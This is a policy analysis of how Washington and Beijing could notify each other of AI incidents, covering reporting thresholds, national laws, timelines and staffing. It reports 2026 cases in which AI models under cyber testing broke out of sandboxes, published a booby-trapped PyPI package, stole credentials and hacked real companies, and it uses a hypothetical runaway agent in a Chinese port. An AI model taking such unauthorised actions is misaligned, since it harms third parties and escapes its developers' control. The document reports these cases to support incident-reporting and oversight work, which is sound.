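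China's own rules for cybersecurity incidents are a possible alternative model. They sort incidents into four tiers, and operators have to report only those in the upper three, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). An incident needs to meet only one of a tier's criteria to qualify for it, and is assigned to the highest tier it qualifies for, as PwC's *The Next Move* explains. Some of the criteria are numerical, which leaves less room for dispute. However, the rules define an incident by its harm to the country, society or economy, which presumably means China's, so they might not require a report if a Chinese AI agent were operating out of control in a US water utility.

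### Which kinds of incident belong

**Malfunctions** are the easiest incidents to agree to report. In *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 policy and company documents from the two countries and found that both sides worried about the reliability of AI systems. They collected the documents in April 2024, and about two thirds were Chinese, so this is only modest evidence about what the two governments think now. Still, a government that reports a malfunction admits to a faulty product but not to hostile intent, which is one of the least damaging admissions it could make.

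Bessent told Axios that the New York talks covered uncontrolled AI agents. The trigger for reporting a loss of control should be a plain fact, such as that the developer cannot stop the system or does not know where it is running. Gomez and Machado would report such cases abroad immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm, because there is little time to stop the system.

**Theft of model weights** is also on their immediate list. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The developer may detect the theft but is unlikely to see any of the harm that follows, so reporting only after harm occurs would be too late.

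Yet Washington and Beijing are most likely to stay silent about stolen model weights. If Chinese hackers are the main suspects, Washington will not notify Beijing. If criminals took the weights, Chinese intelligence would learn from a notice that a copy of a leading American model is available to whoever finds it first, and Beijing would have the same worry about a stolen Chinese model. Koh and Elmgren cover only theft by third parties, which assumes that somebody already knows who the thief is. A more realistic rule would require notice once the weights are circulating among criminals or in public, when telling the other side reveals little.

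**Misuse by non-state actors** attracts the most political support. Xiao calls it perhaps the most promising area for early cooperation, and Bessent named cyber and biological threats from such groups. The category is hard to apply because someone has to establish that the actor is non-state. Anthropic's investigators write that an attacker's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an operation, since lone individuals now run campaigns that used to take a skilled team. Such incidents are so common that the threshold for reporting them should be higher than for accidents. Help towards a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon would meet that threshold, as would an attack that shuts down a hospital or power grid.

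Gomez and Machado exclude military systems from their test. These systems have a separate track in the memorandum on crisis communications that the two armed forces are due to sign. The word "unexplained" in the 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow, which Ruhl takes as a model, is worth borrowing for either track. The agreement's duty to notify covers any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" in which a nuclear weapon might detonate, so a government can send word before it knows the cause and without accepting blame.

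### Triggers from nuclear safety and public health

Governments have written thresholds for this sort of problem before, and both the United States and China accept two that are in use.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident dates from September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. It applies to accidents at a list of civilian and other facilities, including any nuclear reactor, that a country or its companies run. A notice is due if three things are true:

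- Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to.
- The accident "has resulted or may result in an international transboundary release".
- That release "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

The duty to report therefore depends on how likely an accident is to affect neighbouring countries. An accident whose effects stay inside the plant does not have to be reported, however badly it harms the workers. The convention also covers companies under a country's "jurisdiction or control", which would be useful for AI because an American developer may be testing its model on a contractor's machines in a third country. Governments do not have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but a separate article lets them do so voluntarily, and all five recognised nuclear powers have said they intend to, which is a decent precedent for military AI.

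The convention's weak point is that it does not define "significance". This matters less for nuclear accidents than for AI incidents, because neighbouring countries can measure radiation themselves, whereas an AI agent leaves its traces in its victim's logs, which the victim may never check.

The International Health Regulations, under which countries report outbreaks to the World Health Organization, take a different approach in their Annex 2. Officials who learn of an unusual health event answer four questions:

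1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the country must notify. For a few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, a single case requires notification without going through the questions. For others, such as cholera and Ebola, officials must always go through the questions.

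Under the two-out-of-four rule, no single answer decides whether an event is notifiable. An unusual illness with few victims is notifiable if it could spread, and so is a familiar but deadly one. Officials can answer the questions before they know the cause. The fourth question is the most interesting for AI because it concerns how other governments might react. A country could lose tourists and exports over an outbreak that is under control, and Annex 2 treats that reaction as part of the event. The equivalent risk for AI is that the other government mistakes an accident for an attack.

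Countries still answer Annex 2's questions about themselves, and they have not always answered honestly or quickly. But Annex 2 makes it easier to point out a dishonest answer afterwards.

### A test for AI incidents

An AI notification channel could start with a short list of events that always require a report: a developer cannot stop an AI system that is running outside the developer's machines, the weights of a leading model are circulating among criminals or in public, or a model has given somebody real help towards a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Most of this list comes from Gomez and Machado's immediate triggers.

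For everything else, the duty officer would answer four questions, and two yeses would make a notice due:

1. Is the incident endangering lives or essential services, or likely to?
2. Did an AI system do something that nobody with the authority to do so had approved?
3. Has it got into systems in the other country, or is it likely to?
4. Could the other government take it for a deliberate act by a state?

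Question 2 deliberately asks about authority, not whether an event was "unexpected", as Annex 2 does. After a dozen escapes from test environments, another would no longer be unexpected, so the Annex 2 wording would stop covering them. Asking about authority also means the duty officer doesn't have to judge why the system acted as it did, which can take a long time. In July Anthropic attributed its models' break-ins mainly to a faulty test set-up and said that the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief and that the models had been reckless. Waiting for the right explanation would have delayed a notice by about two months.

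For cross-border hacking, questions 3 and 4 will usually have the same answer, so almost any AI break-in from one country into the other would be notifiable. This is much broader than the IAPS definition. It also covers espionage, and neither government will ever report its own. The two sides would do better to exempt their own deliberate operations tacitly than in writing, since a written exemption would in effect permit those operations.

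### How the cases of 2026 come out

The strict threshold is the IAPS definition, limited to danger in the other country. An incident meets it if it endangers life or property there on a scale that needs an urgent, large response. The loose threshold is the test above.

Anthropic's four cases are the best documented. All of them happened in cybersecurity exercises in which the model had to break into a dummy target, and a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three of them:

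- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour, and the model used the credentials it collected to get into a security company.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
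- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company and stopped when it realised that the company was real.

Anthropic reported the fourth incident in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January after it was unable to abort its task.

The July report also summarises the OpenAI case that prompted Anthropic to look. OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Meta and Google have also confirmed cases, covered in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, August 2026) and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September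 2026). OpenAI described a different sort of event in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), in which a research model gained limited internet access and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

Bessent himself raised the last case. He told Axios that a Kimi model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and that this had helped Beijing see how powerful the technology is. Anthropic's allegation was about what people did, though Bessent's account sounds like a model misbehaving. Anthropic's September report lists distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers, among seven kinds of misuse. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026), Anthropic alleges that Chinese labs used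 thousands of fraudulent accounts to pass customers' prompts to Claude and presented the replies as their own, which exposed military and government data.

The CAC is investigating two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, over potential data leaks to Anthropic, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. China's commerce ministry says American officials' accusations of industrial-scale distillation have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

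None of these cases would have produced a notice under the strict threshold, because no lives were in danger and no emergency services responded. The answers under the loose threshold are judgments based on public accounts, and several depend on where the victims were, which the companies have mostly not disclosed.

| Case | Danger to life or services | Unauthorised act by AI | Reached the other country | Could pass for a state's act | Notice due? |
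|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The port (invented) | not yet | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI models in Hugging Face | no | yes | possibly | possibly | probably |
| Mythos 5's software package | no | yes | likely, through a public library | yes | yes |
| The other three Claude cases | no | yes | unknown | only if it reached China | only if a victim was in China |
| Meta and Google | no | yes | unknown | only if it reached China | only if a victim was in China |
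| OpenAI's research model | no | yes | no sign of it | no | no |
| Kimi and DeepSeek data | arguable | no, on Anthropic's account | yes | yes | yes, if it is an AI incident |

The loose threshold misses the incident involving OpenAI's research model because nothing escaped and caused damage. Yet it is the closest incident on the list to the early stage of a loss of control, and it was serious enough for OpenAI to stop its most advanced work for eleven days. The pause began the same day that Bessent presented his notification proposal to He Lifeng.

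Gomez and Machado would send an alert about a near miss if it reveals a risk that other developers share and have not dealt with. Koh and Elmgren suggest the reporting framework of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) as one basis for a notice template, but the OECD's terms are narrower. Its *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) classes a credible risk without actual harm as an "AI hazard" and keeps "AI incident" for harm. If Washington and Beijing copied those terms into their template, they would exclude near misses, even if neither intended to.

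A near miss does not need an urgent message. The incident with OpenAI's research model belongs in routine information sharing or on the agenda of the next meeting, as long as the company still has the model contained.

The Kimi case fails for a different reason. If the allegation is true, company staff sent their customers' data abroad, and the harm would have been the same if they had sent it to a foreign translation service. The cruder question about causation would therefore exclude it. But Washington's lead official has publicly described it as an AI incident, so the two governments may disagree from the first week about what counts. A notice about it would also have come from the United States, accused Chinese companies of wrongdoing and helped their American competitors, which is roughly what Beijing would expect from an insincere counterpart.

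### Too many notices or too few

People who prefer a strict reporting threshold worry that if notices arrive every day, the duty officer will start to skim them, and an important one may sit in the queue.

Few serious accidents are known so far. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity for signs of internet access and found four incidents of this severity, all from 2026. Adding the cases above from OpenAI, Meta and Google, and the Medicare intrusion in Australia, gives about ten for the American companies in the whole year. Only those that involved China would lead to a notice. The true figure is surely higher, since companies find only the incidents they look for, and it will grow as they run more agents, but a small office could handle several times as many.

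With a low reporting threshold, misuse would flood the channel with reports. Anthropic's threat report describes suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, one of whom broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Another case had thousands of victims. Criminals carry out such attacks all the time, and many must have victims in both countries. This is the main reason to set a higher threshold for misuse than for accidents.

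A loose threshold is also open to abuse. A government planning a deliberate intrusion could first send a dozen true notices about trivial accidents, so that a later notice falsely calling the intrusion an accident would seem routine. Requiring a few checkable facts in every notice would make this take more work, but a patient intelligence service would still manage it.

A strict threshold does harm in cases like the port by preventing notification. The American company knows what happened and its government is willing to tell Beijing, but the official with the checklist finds that nobody is in danger and sends nothing. Meanwhile, Chinese investigators draw their own conclusions. A strict threshold also makes each notice more alarming, because even the first would have to concern a disaster. Officials who had never used the channel for smaller incidents would be slow to use it for a disaster.

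Failing to send a needed notice is worse than sending an unnecessary one, which wastes a few hours and perhaps embarrasses a company. Without the needed notice, a government can end up planning retaliation for an accident. The loose test therefore seems clearly better for accidents that cross the border. The case for it is weaker if every notice reveals something of intelligence value, and each side would then want to send fewer.

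The duty to notify has to run from the discovery of an incident, as the health regulations' duty runs from the official assessment. The earliest Claude case happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. The three cases it disclosed first dated back as far as April. A duty that ran from the event itself would have put Washington in breach before anyone knew there was anything to report. Late notices are still worth sending, because a Chinese investigator with an unexplained intrusion from the spring might otherwise blame American intelligence for a runaway exercise.

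### When the other side learns first

Governments often don't hear about trouble in their own countries' systems, although all of this assumes that they do. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's July account, the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. In the port case, by contrast, the port's staff see the stolen passwords before the company has read its logs.

Under Article 9 of the health regulations, a country that finds evidence of a health risk outside its territory, such as a sick traveller arriving from abroad, should tell the World Health Organization within a day as far as practicable. The AI equivalent of the traveller is the traffic between the port and an American data centre. China would notify the United States that something resembling an American agent was in the port's network, and American officials would then ask their companies and reply.

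Requiring a government to report an incident when it sees only the effects, such as an intrusion into a port's network, would be a mistake. If the intrusion is deliberate, the notice tells the intruder that it has been detected, and the intruder can wipe the traces or move elsewhere. Any government that suspects spying will keep quiet for a while, with good reason. A fairer arrangement would put the duty to report on the government whose company runs the AI system and give the affected government a right to ask.

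So far, the side that first learns of a problem has tended to go public. Anthropic published its allegations about Chinese customers' data in a report. Xiao notes that China's National Vulnerability Database announced what it called a backdoor in Claude, after which Alibaba banned the model internally. A private notice might have got either problem fixed with less ill feeling, but publicity has commercial and political uses that a notice lacks, so a channel will not remove the incentive to go public.

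Bessent said in November that either nation could alert the other to incidents involving "its models", but that wording is hard to apply to models anyone can download. He complained to Axios that Chinese open models can be "imported anywhere in the world". Moonshot cannot see what a criminal in a third country does with a downloaded copy of Kimi, and neither can Beijing. Anthropic can see much of what people do with Claude because they use it on servers the company can monitor for abuse. If the duty to report follows the model's country of origin, American officials will have far more to report than Chinese ones, and may suspect Beijing of holding back. Chinese officials could reply that the break-ins of 2026 mostly came from American labs testing their models' hacking abilities without the usual safeguards. It would be simpler to put the duty on whichever government has jurisdiction over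 the people operating the system, or over the company that holds the logs.

Sometimes a third party learns of an incident before either government does. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that the American model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Had the model reached a Chinese network, Britain could have told Beijing directly, or told Washington and left it to pass the message on. Beijing would be in a similar position in Ruhl's scenario, where China is the first to notice that a third country's AI is behaving strangely.

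For these cases, question 3 should cover any incident that is likely to reach either country, whoever built the system. The government that knows about the incident would also need the third country's permission to share what that country told it in confidence. In a fast-moving incident, it might have to send the notice before getting permission and apologise afterwards.

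## Getting the facts from companies to governments in time

In the port case, engineers at the company testing the runaway agent would be the first Americans to learn about it. They would have to notice that it had escaped and tell a colleague with the authority to report it. The company would then have to inform a government agency before officials in Washington could decide whether to tell Beijing. Laws in both countries set deadlines for informing an agency, but hardly any for the other steps.

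The Frontier Model Forum presented its three categories at a workshop of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in May. Its slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define them like this:

- **Information sharing** is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Its purpose is prevention, and information flows in every direction.
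- **Incident reporting** is a formal notification to a government body, within a set time, that a qualifying incident has happened. It usually goes one way, from company to regulator, and gives the regulator an overview of the industry.
- **Incident response** is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it. A company's own teams and the people affected do this together in real time.

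California's AI law and the state laws that follow it deal with incident reporting. A notice through the channel resembles an incident report, but it has to move as fast as incident response, before the port's investigators have reached a conclusion. A report that reaches a regulator after two weeks may be good enough for oversight but too late for the channel. The Forum warns against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond.

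### Inside the company

California's SB 53 counts its reporting deadline from when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that looks less carefully can report later or not at all. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the earliest of its four break-ins.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six AI companies signed on 29 September, may help get the facts to governments in time. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team and then an external auditor would check that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee would receive the reports.

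The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form the team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold the first board review by then. All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. More importantly for the channel, the reports go only to the company's own board, and the accord does not commit anyone to tell the government about an incident.

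The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group whose 120-odd members include Nvidia and Cisco, published a reporting standard called SAFE in August, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). Members must report AI agents that get into other people's systems, along with near misses, and must keep the prompts, tool calls and credentials involved. A company that followed SAFE would have records that Chinese investigators could compare with the port's.

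The news then has to get from an engineer to somebody who can report it. SB 53 sets no time limit for this step, and it leaves room to argue about when a company has "discovered" an incident. That could be when the engineer sees strange traffic, or several days later, when the lawyers agree on what the traffic was. SB 53 protects some employees who go around their managers. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that firms that evaluate models get no protection from retaliation, although they may well see an escape first. New York's legislators removed whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act before they finished it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

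### What American companies must report

Three states have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents, but only California's is in force. A federal law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), will require victims of hacking to report it, but its final rule was still pending in September 2026, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026).

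| Law | In force | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | since 1 January 2026 | AI developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | from 1 January 2027 | AI developers | an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | from 1 January 2027 | AI developers | state emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk to life |
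| Federal, CIRCIA | final rule pending in September 2026 | operators of critical infrastructure | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom payment |

California also gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the text of the law on CounselStack, they must report it to whichever authority is appropriate, which need not be the Office of Emergency Services. It could be a local police department that doesn't know about a notification channel with Beijing.

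The bigger gap is in what counts. SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- theft of model weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

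"Catastrophic" here means about fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The break-in at the port has hurt nobody and cost far less, so the company does not have to report it unless the agent also deceived its developer. Companies probably did not have to report most of the 2026 break-ins by American models either, though they made them public. Under the loose threshold for notices between governments, one government would therefore be expected to notify the other of an event that no American company has to report to any American official.

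New York's law won't fix this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that it defines catastrophic risk the same way California does. Both states also require the same contents in a report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident came from the company's internal use of a model. A useful notice to Beijing would need to include the addresses the agent worked from and whether the company has stopped it, but neither state's form requires either.

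Illinois's law may be broader. Capitol News Illinois describes a duty to report incidents that could harm the state, which would still not cover harm to a port in China.

Incident reports made to a state may also not reach the federal government. California law allows officials to forward them but doesn't require it or set a deadline, and it tells officials to strongly consider trade secrets and national security first. Both concerns are reasonable, and either would give a careful state lawyer reason to hold a report about a Chinese port for a couple of days.

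All federal measures specific to AI developers are voluntary. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for the government to vet advanced models for up to a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The accompanying framework is secret. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release details. The framework could include a promise to report incidents, but outsiders, including Beijing, cannot know.

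CAISI, which is part of NIST, also has agreements with the main labs. Under the most recent ones, Google, Microsoft and xAI share early versions of their models for evaluation, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Koh and Elmgren call CAISI the government's main point of contact with frontier developers. It is probably the quickest route, because a company's safety staff would already know someone there to phone. But the agreements cover testing, so a company would not have to report an incident if its lawyers advised against it.

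A White House proposal would override state AI laws, though it had not become law by July, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). If Congress adopted it without a federal duty to report, the federal government would lose the only mandatory AI incident reports it might have drawn on.

### What Chinese companies must report

China's rules require much faster reporting, but they were written for ordinary cyberattacks. The 2025 National Emergency Response Plan gives AI less prominence than Koh and Elmgren's description suggests. In the plan's Chinese text, AI safety appears alongside data security in a long list of things officials should monitor. The plan's classes of emergency include network, data and information security incidents but do not mention AI.

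The Party's central cyberspace office (the CAC under another name) coordinates the response to those incidents. The police ministry coordinates the response to major "social safety" emergencies, which include those involving foreigners. An incident involving an American AI agent in a Chinese port could plausibly fall into either category. The plan forbids late, false or incomplete reports and requires officials to report immediately anything that might grow into a major emergency, but it sets no deadline in hours.

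The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) sets deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents in measures that took effect on 1 November 2025. The underlying duties come from earlier laws, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025). According to the translation in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell the responsible agency and the police. The agency then has half an hour to pass the most serious cases to the national level. Most other companies have four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office, which has another hour to tell the CAC.

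The two-stage report is worth copying. An operator that cannot yet explain an incident may first send only what it knows, such as the systems affected, the time, the impact and the steps taken. It then has 24 hours to add the probable cause and any leads on the attacker. This largely addresses the Forum's concern about deadlines that leave no time for proper analysis.

The measures cover hardware and software faults as well as attacks, according to the CAC's published Q&A, so the port would not have to know whether an attacker was involved. But an incident must reach a minimum severity to be reportable. One trigger for the lowest reportable tier is a leak of personal information on more than a million people, as Morgan Lewis notes. If the agent has taken only some passwords and scheduling files, the port might decide that the measures don't apply.

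California's law requires the developer to report what its model did, while China's requires the network operator to report what happened to its network. This is another reason a Chinese company might not have to tell the CAC about an AI agent running uncontrolled in an Ohio water utility.

### The port case by the clock

To give both sets of rules something to work on, suppose the agent changes the port's schedules and a crane injures a dock worker. That makes it a loss of control that causes injury, which California's law covers, and serious enough for China's national authorities. Suppose also that the American company finds out ten hours after the port does, and shuts the agent down at once. If everybody uses all the time the law allows, events go like this:

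| Hours after the port notices | In China | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | port staff see the stolen passwords in use | nobody knows |
| 1 | port must have told its agency and the police | |
| 1.5 | national authorities must have the report | |
| 10 | | company discovers the escape and stops the agent |
| about 24 | port must have added the probable cause and any suspects | |
| 82 | | New York's deadline, if its law were in force |
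| 370 | | California's deadline |

Beijing's officials would have the port's report more than fifteen days before the company had to report to any American official. After the company's deadline at hour 370, California would review the report and decide whether to tell Washington, and federal officials would then decide whether to notify Beijing. None of these steps has a deadline. If the company had failed to stop the agent, the 24-hour rule would apply and its first report would be due at hour 34. A company therefore gets longer to report an incident it has contained, although Beijing needs the explanation just as much.

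Under China's emergency plan, officials should also normally hold a first press conference within 24 hours of a serious emergency. Beijing could publicly present its theory of the attack while the American company was still legally allowed to say nothing.

These deadlines are maximums, and a sensible company would call CAISI the same evening. The main delays would then be in the federal government, which must decide whether to notify China and clear what the notice may say about the company, because federal officials can be prosecuted for disclosing trade secrets without legal authority. This would be faster, but it depends on the judgment of whoever is in charge at the company that night.

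If the countries were reversed, the Ohio utility would have 72 hours to report once the CIRCIA rule takes effect, and the Chinese company behind the agent might never have to report. In both directions, the law gets information to the victim's government sooner than to the government that could explain the incident. Giving the affected government a right to ask the other government about an incident would shorten the wait. If Beijing inquired two hours into an incident, CAISI could call the labs, and the company responsible might learn from that call that its agent had escaped its control.

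Slow reporting rules also make it easier for a government to hide what it knows. For two weeks after an incident, Washington could plausibly say that no company had told it anything, even if one had called privately on the first evening. Chinese officials, whose own operators report within hours, might not believe this even if it were true. Beijing has a similar excuse for harm that Chinese companies cause abroad, and American officials would be just as sceptical.

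### Why a company may hold back

A company that reports the injury at the port is admitting that its product hurt somebody, and the worker's lawyers could use that admission in a lawsuit. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but its incident section doesn't protect the company in court. CIRCIA does more by keeping infrastructure operators' reports out of evidence, and a federal rule for AI developers could copy this. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have gone further and shielded developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. However, as introduced in February, the bill offered the shield to companies that publish safety protocols and transparency reports, so it would have given them no extra reason to report an accident.

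Even if nobody sues, companies worry about their share price, because investors and customers may leave after hearing that a company lost control of an agent. Confidential reporting mostly addresses this worry, since California will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. But with a handful of developers and perhaps ten known cases a year, readers will probably guess which companies were involved.

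Secrecy is another obstacle, because an honest account of an escape shows how a lab tests its models and what they can do. California lets companies mark parts of their reports as trade secrets, and those parts may be missing even from the copies legislators see, according to CalMatters (2025). None of these protections was designed for reports whose contents might go to a foreign government. A company's lawyers could reasonably ask whether the details will reach Chinese competitors, and nobody in Washington can currently promise that they won't.

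Fines do little to offset any of this in the United States. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for a frontier lab. China relies more on punishment. Operators who report late or falsely face heavier penalties if serious harm follows, and those who respond and report properly may get lighter ones or none. That gives operators a decent incentive to report, but the CAC both receives the reports and investigates the companies. Moonshot and DeepSeek, which are under investigation now, have good reason to be careful what they tell it.

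US aviation avoids this conflict by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run the regulator's confidential reporting system. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed the same arrangement for AI, with NIST collecting voluntary reports in confidence at a cost of $10–25 million a year. Companies that let NIST share redacted versions of their reports would get better access to everyone else's. The proposal was meant to improve domestic safety, but NIST also houses CAISI, so the reports would reach the agency most able to judge whether Beijing needs to know. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) draws on nine safety-critical industries and considers combining mandatory reporting above a threshold with voluntary channels. For US–China notification, the mandatory part could be limited to requiring developers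 to tell CAISI within hours if one of their systems had entered a network abroad without permission.

Faster reporting may not require an act of Congress. SB 53 allows California to accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own reporting rules if the federal standard is at least as strict. New York's office can also approve federal alternatives, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. In California, a developer that chose the federal route would break state law if it failed to follow the guidance. CAISI could therefore write a voluntary standard with a short deadline for the first report and let the states enforce it.

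The weakness is that developers would have to opt in to a stricter rule. Some might do so to file one report instead of three, especially if the federal version came with protection in court, though that protection would probably require Congress to act. In China, the CAC could extend its measures to cover harm that Chinese-run AI systems cause abroad. Companies that already have four hours to report a serious breach of their own networks could meet the same deadline for breaches of other people's networks.

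## Who staffs each end

Suppose the company in the port case phones CAISI on the evening it discovers that its agent has escaped. Someone in Washington then has to turn the call into a notice, and someone in Beijing has to interpret it and get it to the people investigating the port. Neither government has named anyone for these jobs.

Each end needs a duty officer at all hours, because Beijing is twelve or thirteen hours ahead of Washington and offices keeping ordinary business hours would never be open at the same time. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, which is more than four full-time jobs even without allowing for illness and holidays. The duty officer also needs to be able to translate or have a translator available. Chinese has a single common word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", so a hurried translation could describe a safety failure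 as a security breach.

Few duty officers will know whether an agent that copies passwords is behaving the way such agents usually do, so they need technical staff on call who can question the company and spot missing details. Several departments and their lawyers would normally review a message telling a rival government about an embarrassing accident. The channel therefore needs an official who can approve notices alone, or a rule that lets the duty officer send certain notices without asking.

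### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Washington and Moscow solved most of these problems in the 1980s. They signed the agreement on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers on 15 September 1987, after several scares in 1983, including a Soviet false alarm of five American missiles. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) traces the idea to a working group under Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner. The group wanted the centres to discuss nuclear doctrine and help manage incidents. Soviet negotiators insisted on a smaller role, and the two governments settled for a secure link for sending the notices that other treaties require.

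The American centre belongs to the State Department and the Russian one to the defence ministry. Koh and Elmgren write that the US director is a State Department official and the deputy is a senior military officer, traditionally from the Air Force. They suggest copying this for AI, with a director from State and a deputy from CAISI.

Watch officers in Washington cover the day in three eight-hour shifts, and one officer on each shift must be qualified in Russian, according to *NRRC Watch Center*, an old State Department web page. Communications specialists operate the terminals. When Time magazine visited in 2023, a handful of officers were running the centre from a windowless fifth-floor room. The centre had two back-up sites and was linked to Russia by satellite and undersea cable.

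Each notice a treaty requires has its own form, with wording and layout that the governments agreed in advance. The US military sends a draft notice to the centre, where a watch officer checks it against the form and the treaty and other staff review it. The centre then transmits it in English within a set time window, and the receiving government translates it. When a Russian notice arrives, an American watch officer translates it, sometimes with software, which works well because the phrases are fixed. If the message is urgent, the officer phones the military and intelligence agencies on a secure line before the written version is ready.

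Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe these notices as "in essence preauthorized". The governments gave permission when they agreed on the form, so nobody has to ask each time. This is probably the most important feature for an AI channel to copy. In the port case, a duty officer could send the basic facts on the first evening, while any statement about causes waited for senior officials.

The centres exchanged 1,800 messages in their first year. The American centre was handling about 6,500 notices a year by 2019 and about 5,000 in 2022, counting all the governments and treaties it served. About 2,000 of the 2022 notices were under New START, the US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Staff also test the Russian line every two hours by contacting a person at the other end, which adds more than 4,000 exchanges a year.

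At the 2022 rate, each shift would handle four or five notices. Officers who do this every day know the forms by heart and can tell when a message looks odd. If the link breaks, they find out within two hours. Some have also met the people at the other end. Two Russian watch officers visited Washington in March 2004, and American officers were due in Moscow the next month, as Johnson (2004) reported in *U.S., Russian Nuclear Risk Watch Officers Begin Exchange Program*.

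Practised staff were useful on 11 September 2001. The US military was going on high alert and had lost its usual link to the Russian military in the attack on the Pentagon. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the centre to tell Moscow about the alert and that "This is not directed at Russia". No treaty required that message and no form existed for it. Gottemoeller and Zhukov recommend a special crisis notice that the system would immediately flag as urgent.

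An AI channel would have far less traffic. The nearest comparison is the centre's cybersecurity work, which began with Russia in 2013 and later included a wider group of European countries. From 2017 to 2022 the centre recorded 26 cyber notices, about four a year. With so few known AI incidents, an AI desk could go months without a notice, and its staff would get practice only from routine exchanges, drills, or other work.

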